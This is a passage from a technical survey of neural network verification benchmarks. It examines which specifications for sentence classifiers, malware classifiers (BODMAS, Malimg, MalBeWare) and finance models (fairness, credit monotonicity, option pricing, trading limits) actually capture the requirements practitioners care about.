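That is about 5% for 20 versions, 55% for 100 and 90% for 600. Real coordinates may depend on each other, which would raise these figures. But a user who words the question unusually may be further from the generated versions than those versions are from each other.

The benchmark reduces the gap by fitting each box to its sentences instead of using a cube of fixed width around one vector. Three further measurements would show how much of the gap remains. The first is coverage, the number of held-out rewordings, preferably written by people, that fall inside the box built from the others. The second is contamination, the number of sentences from the opposite class inside the box. A single one makes the specification wrong, since a correct classifier would have to violate it. The third is the distance from each counterexample to the nearest vector that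 belongs to a real sentence. If that distance is large, the counterexample is weak evidence about how the network handles real text.

As with the database keys, running the classifier on every generated version is quick and shows exactly how it classifies each one. A proof is more useful than this test only if the rest of the box contains sentences that people will type.

### Which changes weaken the guarantee?

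In all four fields, the proposers started with a requirement that practitioners would recognise, then changed part of it to suit the verifiers or the data. How much the change matters depends on whether proving the new requirement also proves the original.

| Change | Does a proof still imply the original requirement? | Does a counterexample still refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| NN4Sys: remove the layers that select a resolution | Yes | Yes |
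| ml4acopf: build the constraint equations into the network | Yes, if they are correct | Yes, if they are correct |
| ml4acopf: let all loads vary independently | Yes, for real loads inside the box | Only if the loads can occur |
| Collins RUL: compare with one reference point | No | Yes |
| NN4Sys: replace the tree with one network | No | No |
| safeNLP: replace the rewordings with a box | Only for rewordings inside the box | Only if the vector belongs to a rewording |

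The power-grid benchmark keeps most of its original meaning, because its unrealistic loads make the property harder to satisfy and so do not weaken a proof. The RUL benchmark has the opposite problem, in that its monotonicity property is easier to satisfy than intended, but its proposers could repair this with a second copy of the network. Repairing the database-index benchmark would require restoring the original tree. The text benchmark is the hardest to repair, because nobody has a formula for the set of sentences with the same meaning.

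## What should be proved about a malware classifier?

A malware classifier labels programs as malicious or benign. Unlike the networks for maintenance or power grids, it has opponents, because malware authors can keep altering a program until the classifier labels it benign. A defender therefore wants a malicious program to stay detected however its author alters it, as long as it still does its damage. Existing benchmarks test only whether the label stays the same under small changes to the classifier's numerical inputs.

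### Programs as lists of features and as images

*Case Study* (Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes two common ways to turn a program into numbers. The first is a vector of features, which are measurements of the file and its behaviour. Static analysis takes features from the file without running it, such as its size, headers and text strings. Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as its network activity. The BODMAS dataset has 2,381 features for each of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs, collected between August 2019 and September 2020.

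The other way to represent a file is as a grey-scale image. Each byte is a number from 0 to 255 that sets the brightness of one pixel, and a script arranges the pixels in a grid. Related programs often produce similar patterns. The Malimg dataset contains 9,339 such images from 25 malware families, which are groups of programs that share code or behaviour. It has no benign programs, so a network trained on it learns to tell families apart, not to detect malware.

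### What the Vanderbilt researchers proved

Researchers at Vanderbilt University published benchmark datasets of both kinds in 2023. The 2024 case study verified networks trained on BODMAS and Malimg, and the property was local robustness in both cases.

Of the three tiny BODMAS networks, one is linear and the others have a single hidden layer of 4 or 16 ReLUs. All three classify about 99% of the test programs correctly. Because the features have very different ranges, Robinette and colleagues let each feature change by a fixed percentage of its own range. They ran two verifiers, NNV and nnenum, on 100 randomly chosen test programs. The table shows the share of programs for which nnenum proved that the network gives the correct label under all such changes.

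| Features that may change | Number | Permitted change | Linear network | 16 ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,381 | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% | 94%, 61%, 19% | 100%, 71%, 34% |
| Discrete and continuous | 39 | 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1% | 98%, 98%, 96% | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Discrete only | 34 | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1% | 96%, 90%, 68% | 100%, 99%, 92% |
| Continuous only | 5 | 1%, 5%, 10% | 95%, 84%, 56% | 100%, 96%, 82% |

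At a permitted change of 0.1%, the linear network's share rises from 19% to 96% when only the discrete and continuous features may change. Robinette and colleagues take this as evidence that it is important to choose meaningful features. However, the number of features could explain the difference by itself. For a linear network, the label holds exactly when

$$s(x) > \varepsilon \sum_{i \in S} |w_i|\, r_i,$$

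where $s(x)$ is the lead of the correct class over the other, $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$ in that lead, $r_i$ is the feature's range, and $S$ is the set of features that may change. With all features in $S$, the sum has about 61 times as many terms as with 39. The study also finds discrete features more sensitive than continuous ones, but it compares 34 features with five. Comparing equally large random subsets of each type would separate the two effects.

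The formula also shows that a linear network needs no verifier, and NNV and nnenum always certified the same share of programs for it. On the network with 16 ReLUs, NNV's share was up to seven percentage points lower than nnenum's, because its approximate bounds left some cases unknown.

For Malimg, the researchers shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear network and two networks with one convolutional layer. They tested five images from each family. When each pixel could change by up to 1/255, nnenum certified between 90% and 94% of the images. At 3/255, it certified 82% for the linear network but only 64% for the largest. Some of the largest network's cases timed out, so its lower figure does not show that it is less robust.

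The averages hide large differences between families. At 2/255, NNV certified all five images on all three networks for 14 of the 25 families, but none on any network for Autorun.K and Swizzor.gen!I. Robinette and colleagues note that scarce training data does not explain this, because Skintrim.N had the fewest training images (55) and all of its test images passed. Some of the failures may not involve robustness, because the specification requires the true family, and an image that the network misclassifies before any change also counts as a failure.

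### MalBeWare and a newer benchmark

The networks in MalBeWare, VNN-COMP's undescribed malware benchmark, probably come from this case study. They have about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters. A linear network from $64 \times 64 = 4096$ pixels to 25 families has

$$4096 \times 25 + 25 = 102{,}425$$

parameters. A network with 16 filters of 3 by 3 pixels, followed directly by the output layer, has

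$$16 \times 62^2 \times 25 + 185 = 1{,}537{,}785.$$

Both numbers fit, and if the match is right, a counterexample in MalBeWare is an image of malware that the network assigns to the wrong family. That error can mislead an analyst deciding how to respond to an infection, but it does not let malware pass as harmless.

The benchmark has 50 specifications for each of three networks and allows about 100 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN settled all 150 instances in 2026, 121 as unsat and 29 as sat. Even the minimal verifier SuperSimple settled 149. Its developer built it partly to identify benchmarks that are now too easy to distinguish between modern verifiers, and MalBeWare seems to be one of them. It still separates the weaker tools, as nnenum settled 58% and received two penalties for wrong answers, and n2v settled 40%.

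A newer proposal, *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification* (Argelich, 2026), provides a model in ONNX format and a set of VNN-LIB files. Detecting malware is closer to a defender's main concern than sorting known malware into families, provided that the specifications describe changes a malware author could make.

### Why a small ball fits malware badly

A malware author can change a program only in ways that keep it working. The change doesn't need to be invisible in a picture of the program's bytes, because nobody checks a program by looking at one. Robinette and colleagues nevertheless describe adversarial changes to malware images as imperceptible to the human eye, carrying over the idea that a small $\varepsilon$ represents a change a person would not notice in a photograph.

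The processor reads many of a program's bytes as instructions, so raising one of those bytes by 1 can change an instruction or make the program crash. Most images within 1/255 of a working program's full-size image therefore do not belong to a working program. On the other hand, inserting a single byte near the start moves every later byte along by one place. If those later bytes alternate between 0 and 200, each of their pixels changes by 200, far more than the three steps that the case study allowed.

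Shrinking the image reduces both problems. If a 400,000-byte file is shrunk to 4,096 pixels, each pixel covers about 98 bytes. If the shrinking averages them, changing one byte from 0 to 255 moves its pixel by only 2.6 steps, so the region for 3/255 does contain some working programs. It still excludes larger additions. If a file grows by 10% at the end, the longer file has to fit into the same 64 rows, so what was in row 60 moves to about row 55.

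Feature vectors have a different problem because many features are whole numbers. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, where a permitted change of 0.1% of the range is ±0.56. If the feature is a count, this interval contains no whole number other than the original, so for such features the proof establishes no more about real programs than running the network once. At 0.1%, a count can change by 1 only if its range is at least 1,000, and a yes-or-no feature cannot change from 0 to 1. But the largest range among the discrete features is about 4.3 billion, which allows a change of 4.3 million.

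The features also depend on each other. Adding bytes to a file makes it larger, and how often each byte value occurs determines the file's entropy (how evenly the values are distributed). A box lets these features vary independently. The study's set of discrete and continuous features even varies counts and entropy while file size stays fixed, because file size belongs to a separate group of memory-related features.

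Robinette and colleagues recognise part of this problem. They argue that a perturbation should mean something for the original file, and that a slight change to a binary feature does not. Their separate feature sets are a first step, but each is still a box centred on the original program.

### Changes to features and changes to programs

The requirement itself concerns programs. Let $p$ be a malicious program and $T(p)$ the set of altered versions that still do the same damage. Let $\varphi$ be the software that extracts the features, $f$ the network's score for maliciousness, and $t$ the score at which the system raises an alarm. The defender wants

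$$\forall p' \in T(p):\; f(\varphi(p')) \ge t.$$

A verifier cannot search through programs, so it takes a set $B$ of feature vectors and checks whether $f(x) \ge t$ for every $x$ in $B$. As with safeNLP's boxes of sentence vectors, $B$ can leave out vectors that the requirement covers, so that a proof does not establish the whole requirement. It can also include vectors that belong to no program, so that a counterexample may not be real. A small ball usually has both faults, and leaves out versions of a program with a lot of added material.

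Malware is easier to handle than sentences. Much of $\varphi$ is ordinary software with known rules, so an engineer can often work out how a change to the file affects a feature. Defenders also have real examples of $T(p)$, since many malware families have a large number of versions.

Researchers can check how many newer versions of a malware program fall inside the set built around an older version, as they can with held-out rewordings of a sentence. If only 10% do, the proofs do not cover the other 90% of the changes that malware authors actually made. The test cannot show that a set is complete, because malware authors may later make new kinds of changes.

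Counterexamples also need to be checked, but building a working program for each one would be slow and, for malware, risky. Simple consistency rules remove many of them, such as those with 12.4 imported functions or with more bytes of one value than the file has in total. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express some of these rules as linear constraints between features, so a verifier doesn't have to consider vectors that break them. However, it has no type for "a whole number between 0 and 500", so fractional counts have to be filtered out afterwards.

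### One-sided ranges for one direction of change

Adding material to a program is generally easier than removing it, because the program may need what is already there. This suggests an input set in which feature values can increase from the original but not decrease, though whether that works depends on the feature. The table's counts and examples for BODMAS come from Robinette and colleagues. The last column is inferred from the examples, and a developer would have to confirm it for every feature.

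| Feature type | Number | Example | Likely effect of adding material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete | 34 | How often a byte value occurs | Rises or stays the same |
| Memory-related | 16 | File size | Rises or stays the same |
| Binary | 5 | Whether a debug section is present | Stays the same or goes from 0 to 1 |
| Continuous | 5 | Entropy | Can go either way |
| Hashed | 2,091 | Hash of the target system type | Can go either way |
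| Categorical | 8 | Machine type | Stays the same |
| Null | 222 | – | Unclear |

Let $A$ be the set of features that additions can only raise. For a malicious program with features $x$, a one-sided specification is

$$x_i \le x'_i \le x_i + k_i \text{ for } i \in A, \quad x'_i = x_i \text{ for } i \notin A \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge t.$$

The limits $k_i$ should come from a statement about programs, such as "the file at most doubles in size". If a program imports 40 functions, the range might run from 40 to 200. This range extends much further than a ball in the direction that matters, which is upward, and it includes nothing below 40.

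Features that can go either way need a two-sided range, which the extraction rules can supply. Suppose a file contains 100 text strings with an average length of 20 characters. Adding up to 100 strings of 5 to 50 characters each can move the average to anywhere between

$$\frac{100 \times 20 + 100 \times 5}{200} = 12.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{100 \times 20 + 100 \times 50}{200} = 35.$$

A better solution is to give the network the number of strings and their total length instead of the average, because additions can only raise both.

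The hashed features are the biggest obstacle, since they make up 88% of the vector. Hashing assigns items such as names to a fixed number of slots, and each feature summarises one slot. Some hashed features in BODMAS have negative values, which a plain count cannot have, so the extraction software probably adds some items and subtracts others. A new item could then lower a slot's value. If the software only added items, every hashed feature could be included in $A$.

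The specification above also applies only to malicious programs, because malware authors want their programs to look benign, while developers of benign programs rarely want them to look malicious. The case study's certified shares combine both kinds of program. About 43 of the 100 BODMAS test programs are malicious, and for the largest network nnenum certified 34 programs when all features could change by 0.1%. The certified share of malware could therefore be anywhere from zero, if all 34 were benign, to 79%, if all were malicious.

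### Classifiers that are monotone in the added features

A one-sided specification still covers only one known program at a time. If the network's score is monotone in every feature in $A$, over the whole input domain, a single proof covers all programs, including malware that nobody has seen yet. Take a program $p$ that the classifier detects, and let $p'$ be the same program with added material. Every feature in $A$ stays the same or rises, and the others do not change, so

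$$f(\varphi(p')) \ge f(\varphi(p)) \ge t,$$

and the classifier detects $p'$ too. Unlike the one-sided specification, this argument needs no limit on how much the author adds. It does rest on several premises:

- The network uses only features in $A$ and features that additions leave unchanged. A single input such as entropy breaks the argument.
- The extraction software behaves as assumed on every file. If it reads only the first megabyte, or returns zeros when it cannot parse a file, an addition might lower a count.
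- The author only adds. Robinette and colleagues point out that malware authors also encrypt or compress their code to hide it from static analysis, which replaces material and can lower many features at once.
- The classifier detects the original program. Monotonicity does nothing for malware that it misses from the start.

Scaling the features does not affect the argument. The case study subtracts each feature's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which preserves the order of the values.

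Small networks like those in the case study do not need a verifier for this property. With one hidden layer, the score has the form

$$f(x) = c + \sum_j v_j\, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Feature $i$ affects the score through ReLU $j$ with slope $v_j w_{ji}$ when that ReLU is active. If all these products are non-negative, the score cannot fall as the feature rises. The converse also holds if the inputs are unbounded and the weight vectors $w_j$ are linearly independent, as 16 vectors with 2,381 entries nearly always are. Some input then activates only ReLU $j$, and if $v_j w_{ji}$ is negative, raising feature $i$ there lowers the score. Ordinary training produces weights of both signs, so a network is very unlikely to be monotone unless its developers constrain the signs during training. In deeper networks, the effects of negative weights can cancel out, so a verifier that compares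 two copies of the network can prove monotonicity for networks that fail a simple sign rule.

Monotonicity lowers accuracy, because the classifier can't treat anything an attacker could add as evidence that a program is harmless. Suppose a piece of malware encrypts files and contacts a server. A backup program does both, and also has menus, help texts and printing functions. If every feature in $A$ is at least as high for the backup program and the other features are equal, a monotone classifier has to give the backup program at least as high a score, so it must either miss the malware or raise a false alarm about the backup program. An ordinary classifier could separate the two by the help texts, but the malware's author could then add help texts to evade it.

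To measure how much the constraint reduces detection, a developer can train two classifiers on the same data, one with the constraint and one without, and set their alarm thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate. In an invented example, the ordinary classifier detects 95% of malware and the monotone one 85%, so the constraint lowers detection by 10 points when nobody attacks. If the premises hold, the monotone classifier still detects at least 85% after any additions, while the ordinary one has no such lower limit. Which classifier is better depends on how often malware authors use additions and on how many of the ordinary classifier's detections survive them.

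A list of exceptions can reduce false alarms. An organisation could exempt the backup program by its exact cryptographic fingerprint, which changes when anyone alters the file. This removes the false alarm while the network stays monotone.

### How to evaluate a verified malware classifier

The main figure should be the share of malicious test programs that the classifier detects and for which the verifier proves the specification. The false-alarm rate at the same threshold should appear next to it, because a classifier that flags every file satisfies all the specifications in this section. An accuracy of 99% on BODMAS, where 43% of the programs are malicious, is a poor guide to the number of false alarms in use. If an organisation scans a million files a day and 100 of them are malicious, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day, and even a rate of 0.01% would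 produce about 100, as many as there are malicious files.

The results should also be broken down by malware family, since the overall share on Malimg was 83% even though the share for two families was zero. Robinette and colleagues suggest grouping the inputs by difficulty, so a developer could report that a model is robust on levels 1 to 3 but not level 4. Either breakdown needs more than five programs per group, because a classifier that passes on only 55% of a family's programs would still pass on all five about once in 20 tries.

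For each type of feature, a report should state how many features may change and by how much, in their original units. A malware analyst can judge whether "up to 160 more imported functions" is realistic, but can't judge "0.1% of the range". The report should also divide unproved cases into counterexamples, timeouts and programs that the classifier misjudged before any change, because each needs a different remedy.

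The test programs should be newer than the training programs. A random split puts versions of the same malware in both sets and trains the network on malware newer than some of the test programs. BODMAS records dates, so a developer could train on its first eight months and report the results for each of the remaining six. If the certified share falls from month to month, the figure for the first test month is a poor guide to the classifier's performance a year later.

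By late 2026, even the newest programs in BODMAS are six years old, so certified shares on them are weak evidence of protection against current malware. Their age hardly matters for comparing verifiers, because the difficulty of an instance depends on the network and the input set. A proof of global monotonicity remains valid as malware changes, since it does not refer to particular programs. However, the detection rate it preserves goes out of date, so developers need to measure it again on recent malware.

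## What should be proved about a network used in finance?

Banks and traders can state many of their requirements precisely. A lender must not refuse someone because of their sex, another late payment should not improve a credit score, and option prices should not offer a riskless profit. Yet none of the 30 benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026 comes from finance. Outside the competition, researchers have verified fairness on credit and income data and trained credit-scoring networks with certified monotonicity. Verification studies of fraud detection, pricing or trading networks seem rare.

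### Two applicants who differ in one attribute

Individual fairness requires the same decision for any two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age. Let $a$ and $a'$ be two values of that attribute, $x$ all the other inputs, $f$ the network's score and $t$ the score needed for approval. The specification is

$$\forall x, a, a':\; f(x, a) \ge t \;\Leftrightarrow\; f(x, a') \ge t.$$

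It covers the whole input domain, and a verifier can check it with two copies of the network that share the input $x$.

A lender can satisfy this property without a verifier by deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, but other inputs may still be correlated with it. Suppose a network refuses everyone who works part time and approves everyone else. If 40% of female applicants and 10% of male applicants work part time, the network approves 60% of women and 90% of men. It is still individually fair by the definition above, because changing an applicant's sex alone never changes the decision.

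Group measures detect this. For example, disparate impact is the approval rate of the disadvantaged group divided by that of the other group, here $0.6/0.9 \approx 0.67$. However, this ratio depends on who applies, so it cannot be specified as a property of the network alone. Under a causal definition of fairness, changing an applicant's sex would also change the inputs that depend on it, such as working hours. This requires a causal model of the applicants, and people may disagree about that model more than about the network.

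It is also a mistake to make the property too strong. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) also defines a relaxed version, in which the two applicants may differ slightly in other inputs, for example by five years of age. If this version must hold over the whole domain, the network cannot use age at all, because steps of five years connect any two ages, just as small pixel changes connect any two images. The relaxed version is reasonable only for inputs that should not affect the decision, or when it is required only around particular applicants.

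### What the fairness studies found

Biswas and Rajan collected 25 small networks, most of them from Kaggle, that use three public datasets. Adult Census, with 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Bank Marketing, with 45,000 clients of a Portuguese bank, is used to predict whether a client will open a term deposit. Only German Credit, with 1,000 applicants and 20 attributes, concerns lending.

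A general-purpose solver settled one of the 25 networks in 30 hours. Fairify divides the input domain into regions, removes the neurons that are always inactive in a region, and passes the smaller network to the same solver. Fairify settled 19 of the networks with 30 minutes for each. Zhang and Sun (2025) point out in *Correct-By-Construction* that all 19 verdicts were counterexamples, so Fairify proved none of the networks fair.

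When removing provably inactive neurons is not enough, Fairify also removes neurons that seem inactive in simulations. This can change the network's decisions, so any proof applies only to the reduced network. Biswas and Rajan therefore suggest using that network instead of the original.

A counterexample shows that unfair treatment is possible but not how common it is. *FairQuant* (2024) describes a tool that estimates how common it is. For each region of the input domain, the tool bounds each group's score separately. If both ranges lie above the approval threshold, or both below it, everyone in the region gets the same decision regardless of group, and the tool counts the region as fair. Otherwise it splits the region further, up to a set depth. The table gives the results for the German Credit networks with age as the protected attribute.

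| Network | Hidden neurons | Accuracy | Share certified by Fairify | Share certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GC-1 | 50 | 72.67% | 0% | 32.67% | 9.7 s |
| GC-2 | 100 | 74.67% | 0% | 42.21% | 31.7 s |
| GC-3 | 9 | 75.33% | 2.98% | 58.44% | 6.8 s |
| GC-4 | 10 | 70.67% | 99.00% | 99.65% | 0.3 s |
| GC-5 | 124 | 69.33% | 0% | 99.80% | 1.2 s |

On GC-3, Fairify found a counterexample in 194 of 201 regions and certified only six. FairQuant certified over half the domain because it kept splitting regions that contained counterexamples and found large fair parts in them.

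GC-4 and GC-5 look almost perfectly fair, but they are also the least accurate. In German Credit, 700 of the 1,000 applicants are good risks, so a network that approved everybody would be right 70% of the time. GC-4 and GC-5 are about that accurate, and they may give nearly everyone the same answer. A certified share should be reported with the network's accuracy and the accuracy of the best constant answer.

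The shares also refer to possible applicants rather than actual ones. The input domain of GC-3 contains more than 435 trillion combinations of values, and FairQuant weights them all equally, though most don't resemble any real person. If real applicants lie mainly in the undecided 42%, the certified share provides little information about them.

On the other datasets, FairQuant certified 84% to 96% of the domain for the Bank Marketing networks and 19% to 91% for the Adult Census networks. It found counterexamples for all 32 networks in the study, including seven trained on criminal records.

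Tumlin, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues took the local approach in *FairNNV* (2024). They drew 100 people from each dataset, changed only the protected attribute (age for Bank Marketing, sex for the others), and recorded the share for whom the decision provably stayed the same. They tested three networks per dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified share |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Census | 84.5% to 84.8% | 87% to 89% |
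| German Credit | 74.0% to 76.0% | 74% to 77% |
| Bank Marketing | 88.7% to 89.0% | 84% to 89% |

For each of the nine networks, the certified share is within five percentage points of the accuracy. This would be expected if the program compared the decision after the change with the correct label, as robustness checks usually do, instead of with the network's decision before the change. An ordinary mistake would then count as unfairness. This is only a suspicion, because the published definition compares the network's two decisions, but it is worth checking the code before reusing the figures.

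A later paper tests apparently the same two Adult Census networks on a wider property, in which numerical inputs may also vary by up to $\varepsilon$. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, report these certified shares:

| Hidden neurons | Attribute only | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 8 | 89% | 87% | 69% | 22% |
| 50 | 87% | 86% | 71% | 27% |

The fall to 22% and 27% is weak evidence of unfairness. If the inputs are scaled to run from 0 to 1, as is common, $\varepsilon = 0.10$ lets weekly working hours change by about ten and age by about seven years at the same time. Two people who differ that much may well have different incomes. A researcher could separate the effect of the protected attribute from the effect of these other differences by running the same check with the attribute fixed. Only the additional failures that appear when the attribute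 can change would point to unfair treatment.

The times in the two papers also conflict. The 2024 study reports a total of 0.6 seconds for 100 people on each of these two networks, while the 2026 study reports 0.7 to 0.8 seconds per person on a newer computer. One of these labels, "total" or "per person", is probably wrong. At $\varepsilon = 0.10$, the later paper's 99 seconds per person for the network with 50 neurons would add up to almost three hours for 100 people.

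In the 2024 study, Tumlin and colleagues tried to debias the Adult Census networks by retraining them against an adversary, a second network trained to infer a person's sex from the first network's predictions. Disparate impact improved by 0.05 to 0.15 on all three networks, but the certified shares generally fell. They suspect that debiasing works on the training data but fails in the regions between data points.

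The two measures can also conflict. In the part-time example, a network that receives each applicant's sex as an input could equalise the approval rates by accepting some women who work part time while refusing men with otherwise identical inputs. This would improve disparate impact but violate individual fairness, so a lender has to decide which kind of fairness it wants before asking for a proof.

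Zhang and Sun start from a network that a verifier can easily prove fair, such as one with weights close to zero, and train it with updates designed to preserve that property, so they don't have to verify the finished network. The updates use randomised response, which hides the true value of a protected attribute by sometimes replacing it at random. This gives a guarantee over the whole domain where Fairify found no such guarantee, but other inputs can still stand in for the protected attribute, as they can when it is deleted.

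### Another late payment should not help

Monotonicity does not depend on protected attributes at all. It requires that an applicant with a worse record never get a better score. Let $n$ be the number of late payments and $x$ the other inputs. For a score that is higher for better applicants, the specification is

$$n \le n' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x, n') \le f(x, n).$$

Consider an invented network that scores late payments alone:

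$$s(n) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(n) + 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(n - 2).$$

| Late payments | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The score rises from −1 to −0.5 between the second and third late payment and keeps rising. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 0, it rejects those with two or three late payments and approves those with four. Something similar could happen in practice if the training data contain few people with many late payments and the lender accepted those few for other good reasons.

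A local check can easily miss this. The score falls near $n = 0$, as it should, and comparing $n = 0$ with every value up to 6 finds no violation, because no score in that range exceeds the score of 1 at $n = 0$. The global specification covers every pair of values, so a verifier can return $n = 2$ and $n' = 3$ as the counterexample.

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) presents a way to check the slope of the network instead of pairs of inputs. For the example, let $p$ be 1 if the first ReLU is active and 0 otherwise, and let $q$ be the same for the second. The slope is

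$$s'(n) = -p + 1.5\,q.$$

If $p$ and $q$ could take any values, the largest slope would be 1.5, reached when only the second ReLU is active. No $n$ produces this combination, because any $n$ above 2 activates both ReLUs. A mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers, accounts for such connections and finds the true maximum of 0.5. Since this maximum is positive, the network is not monotone.

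The method also repairs the network. During training, a penalty discourages slopes in the wrong direction. If the check still fails, the developer increases the penalty and trains again until the network passes. In the example, training might reduce the factor 1.5 to 0.8. The slope above $n = 2$ would then be −0.2, so the score would never rise as $n$ increases.

A simple sign rule for the weights, like the one used for malware classifiers, would reject even the repaired network, because the second ReLU on its own still raises the score. The slope check accepts the repaired network, but it requires solving an optimisation problem after every attempt.

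*Monotonic Neural Additive Models* (2022) applies monotonicity to credit scoring with a network that adds up separate contributions:

$$f(x) = c + s_1(x_1) + s_2(x_2) + \dots + s_m(x_m).$$

If each $s_i$ is a small ReLU network with one input, as in the late-payment example, its graph consists of straight pieces. A program can compute the slope of each piece, so proving monotonicity is almost trivial. A loan officer can also look at the curve for late payments by itself. However, contributions cannot interact in a purely additive score, so a large debt cannot count more heavily for someone with a low income.

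For general networks, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that checking monotonicity has the same worst-case complexity as certifying robustness, so existing verifiers are suitable for it. Technical difficulty is therefore a weaker reason for the lack of a credit benchmark. A particular monotonicity query over the whole domain may still take much longer than a robustness query in a small region.

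### Option prices and trading orders

A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike $K$, on a future date. Banks may train networks to imitate slow pricing calculations. Whatever the market does, the price $C$ of a call must not rise with the strike, because the right to buy at 100 is worth at least as much as the right to buy at 110. It must also be convex in the strike, meaning that it falls ever more slowly. With all other inputs fixed, the two specifications are

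$$
\begin{aligned}
K \le K' \;&\Rightarrow\; C(K') \le C(K),\\
\delta \ge 0 \;&\Rightarrow\; C(K - \delta) + C(K + \delta) - 2\,C(K) \ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Suppose a network prices calls with strikes of 90, 100 and 110 at 14, 10 and 4. The prices fall as the strike rises, but they are not convex, because $14 + 4 - 2 \times 10 = -2$ is negative. A trader can buy one call at each outer strike for 18, sell two at the middle strike for 20 and keep the difference of 2. On the final date the four options together pay the trader between 0 and 10, so a bank that quoted these prices would give the trader a riskless profit.

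Checking convexity means comparing three runs of the network, which VNN-LIB 2.0 can express with three declarations. This check also needs a tolerance. If every price may be wrong by up to $e$, the left side of the second inequality can be wrong by up to $4e$, so the specification should allow values down to $-4e$. If $4e$ is less than the cost of trading the four options, nobody can profit from the violations this allows.

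For trading, the simplest specification is a limit $L$ on the size of each order:

$$|f(x, h)| \le L.$$

Here $h$ is the number of shares the trader already holds, $x$ contains market data, and $f$ is the number to buy, or to sell if negative. One line of code after the network can enforce this limit by cutting larger orders down to $L$, so a proof adds little. The limit also applies to each order separately, so a program that buys 100 shares every second stays within a limit of 100 but owns 6,000 shares after a minute.

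A limit $H$ on the holding is more useful:

$$|h| \le H \;\Rightarrow\; |h + f(x, h)| \le H.$$

If the condition is true for every order, the holding never leaves the permitted range, by the same induction as for a safety certificate. This remains true when the market fills only part of an order, but not if the program sends a new order while earlier ones are still pending.

Code outside the network could also enforce this limit. Verification is more valuable for properties that compare runs of the network. For example, the smallest possible price change should never alter the order by more than a set amount, and a larger holding should never lead to a larger purchase. A network that never trades satisfies all of these requirements, so a benchmark should also report how profitably the network trades in a simulation.

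### Tables, private data and decision trees

A box, which gives each input a range of real values, describes tabular data such as credit applications badly, partly because some attributes are categories. Developers usually encode the purpose of a loan as several inputs, of which exactly one is 1 and the others are 0. A box that lets each of these inputs range from 0 to 1 also contains a loan that is half for a car and half for furniture, and one with every purpose at once. Requiring the inputs to sum to 1 excludes the loan with every purpose but not the split one. Checking each purpose separately excludes both, but with several such attributes, each combination of values needs its own query.

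As with malware features, some inputs must be whole numbers, so a counterexample with 2.4 late payments describes no possible applicant. When a count has few possible values, the specification can compare neighbouring whole numbers directly.

Some combinations of attribute values cannot occur. Adult Census has an attribute with the values "husband" and "wife", so changing only the sex of a husband produces a combination that does not appear in the 1994 data. German Credit combines sex and marital status in one attribute, so changing the sex also requires choosing a marital status. A fairness specification should include a rule for handling these linked inputs, because the rule can determine whether the network satisfies the specification.

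Other inputs have to agree arithmetically. If the table has columns for late payments in the last 12 months and the last 24 months, a new late payment raises both. A specification that raises the first and keeps the second fixed may describe an impossible record. It is better to start from the event. With $n_{12}$ and $n_{24}$ for the two counts and $m$ for the months since the last late payment, one more late payment means

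$$n'_{12} = n_{12} + 1, \qquad n'_{24} = n_{24} + 1, \qquad m' = 0,$$

and the score must not rise. Ratios need similar care. If the inputs include income, debt and the ratio of debt to income, the precondition should require the ratio times the income to equal the debt, which VNN-LIB 2.0 allows.

Banks can rarely publish their customers' data. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2022) argues for proofs because test data are often proprietary, and a property of the whole input domain can be proved without any. Anonymising data can also remove the meaning of the inputs, which a specification needs. For example, a widely used public dataset on card fraud replaces almost all its inputs with unnamed mathematical combinations of them, so nobody can specify whether the risk should rise or fall as a given combination increases.

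The network itself may be secret too. *FairProof* (2024) offers a method for this case. The lender publishes a commitment to the weights, which hides them but prevents the lender from swapping them later. For a given applicant, the lender then computes a distance within which the network provably treats similar people alike. A zero-knowledge proof shows that this calculation used the committed weights, without revealing them. This could help an applicant or an auditor, but not a public benchmark, because verification tools need to read the network.

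Many lenders do not use neural networks. Logistic regression and ensembles of decision trees are common for tabular data, and popular software for training trees can enforce monotonicity during training. In logistic regression, the sign of a feature's coefficient determines whether the prediction rises or falls with that feature. The specifications in this section apply to these models without change, but most neural network verifiers cannot take such models as input. If a monotone tree ensemble predicts defaults as well as a network does, a lender has little reason to choose the network and then try to verify it.

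### Legal duties for credit models

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those for detecting financial fraud. Systems for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance are also high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and achieve appropriate accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, until 2 December 2027 in the case of credit scoring. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review.

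The Act does not require formal proofs. A proof of monotonicity or individual fairness could go into the technical documentation as evidence about the model's behaviour, but it could not replace examination of the data or human oversight. A proof of individual fairness would also not rule out indirect discrimination through other inputs.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to base decisions on attributes such as race, sex or marital status. It treats age differently. A statistically sound scoring system may use age, provided that it treats applicants of 62 or older at least as favourably as younger ones. This can be written as a specification almost word for word:

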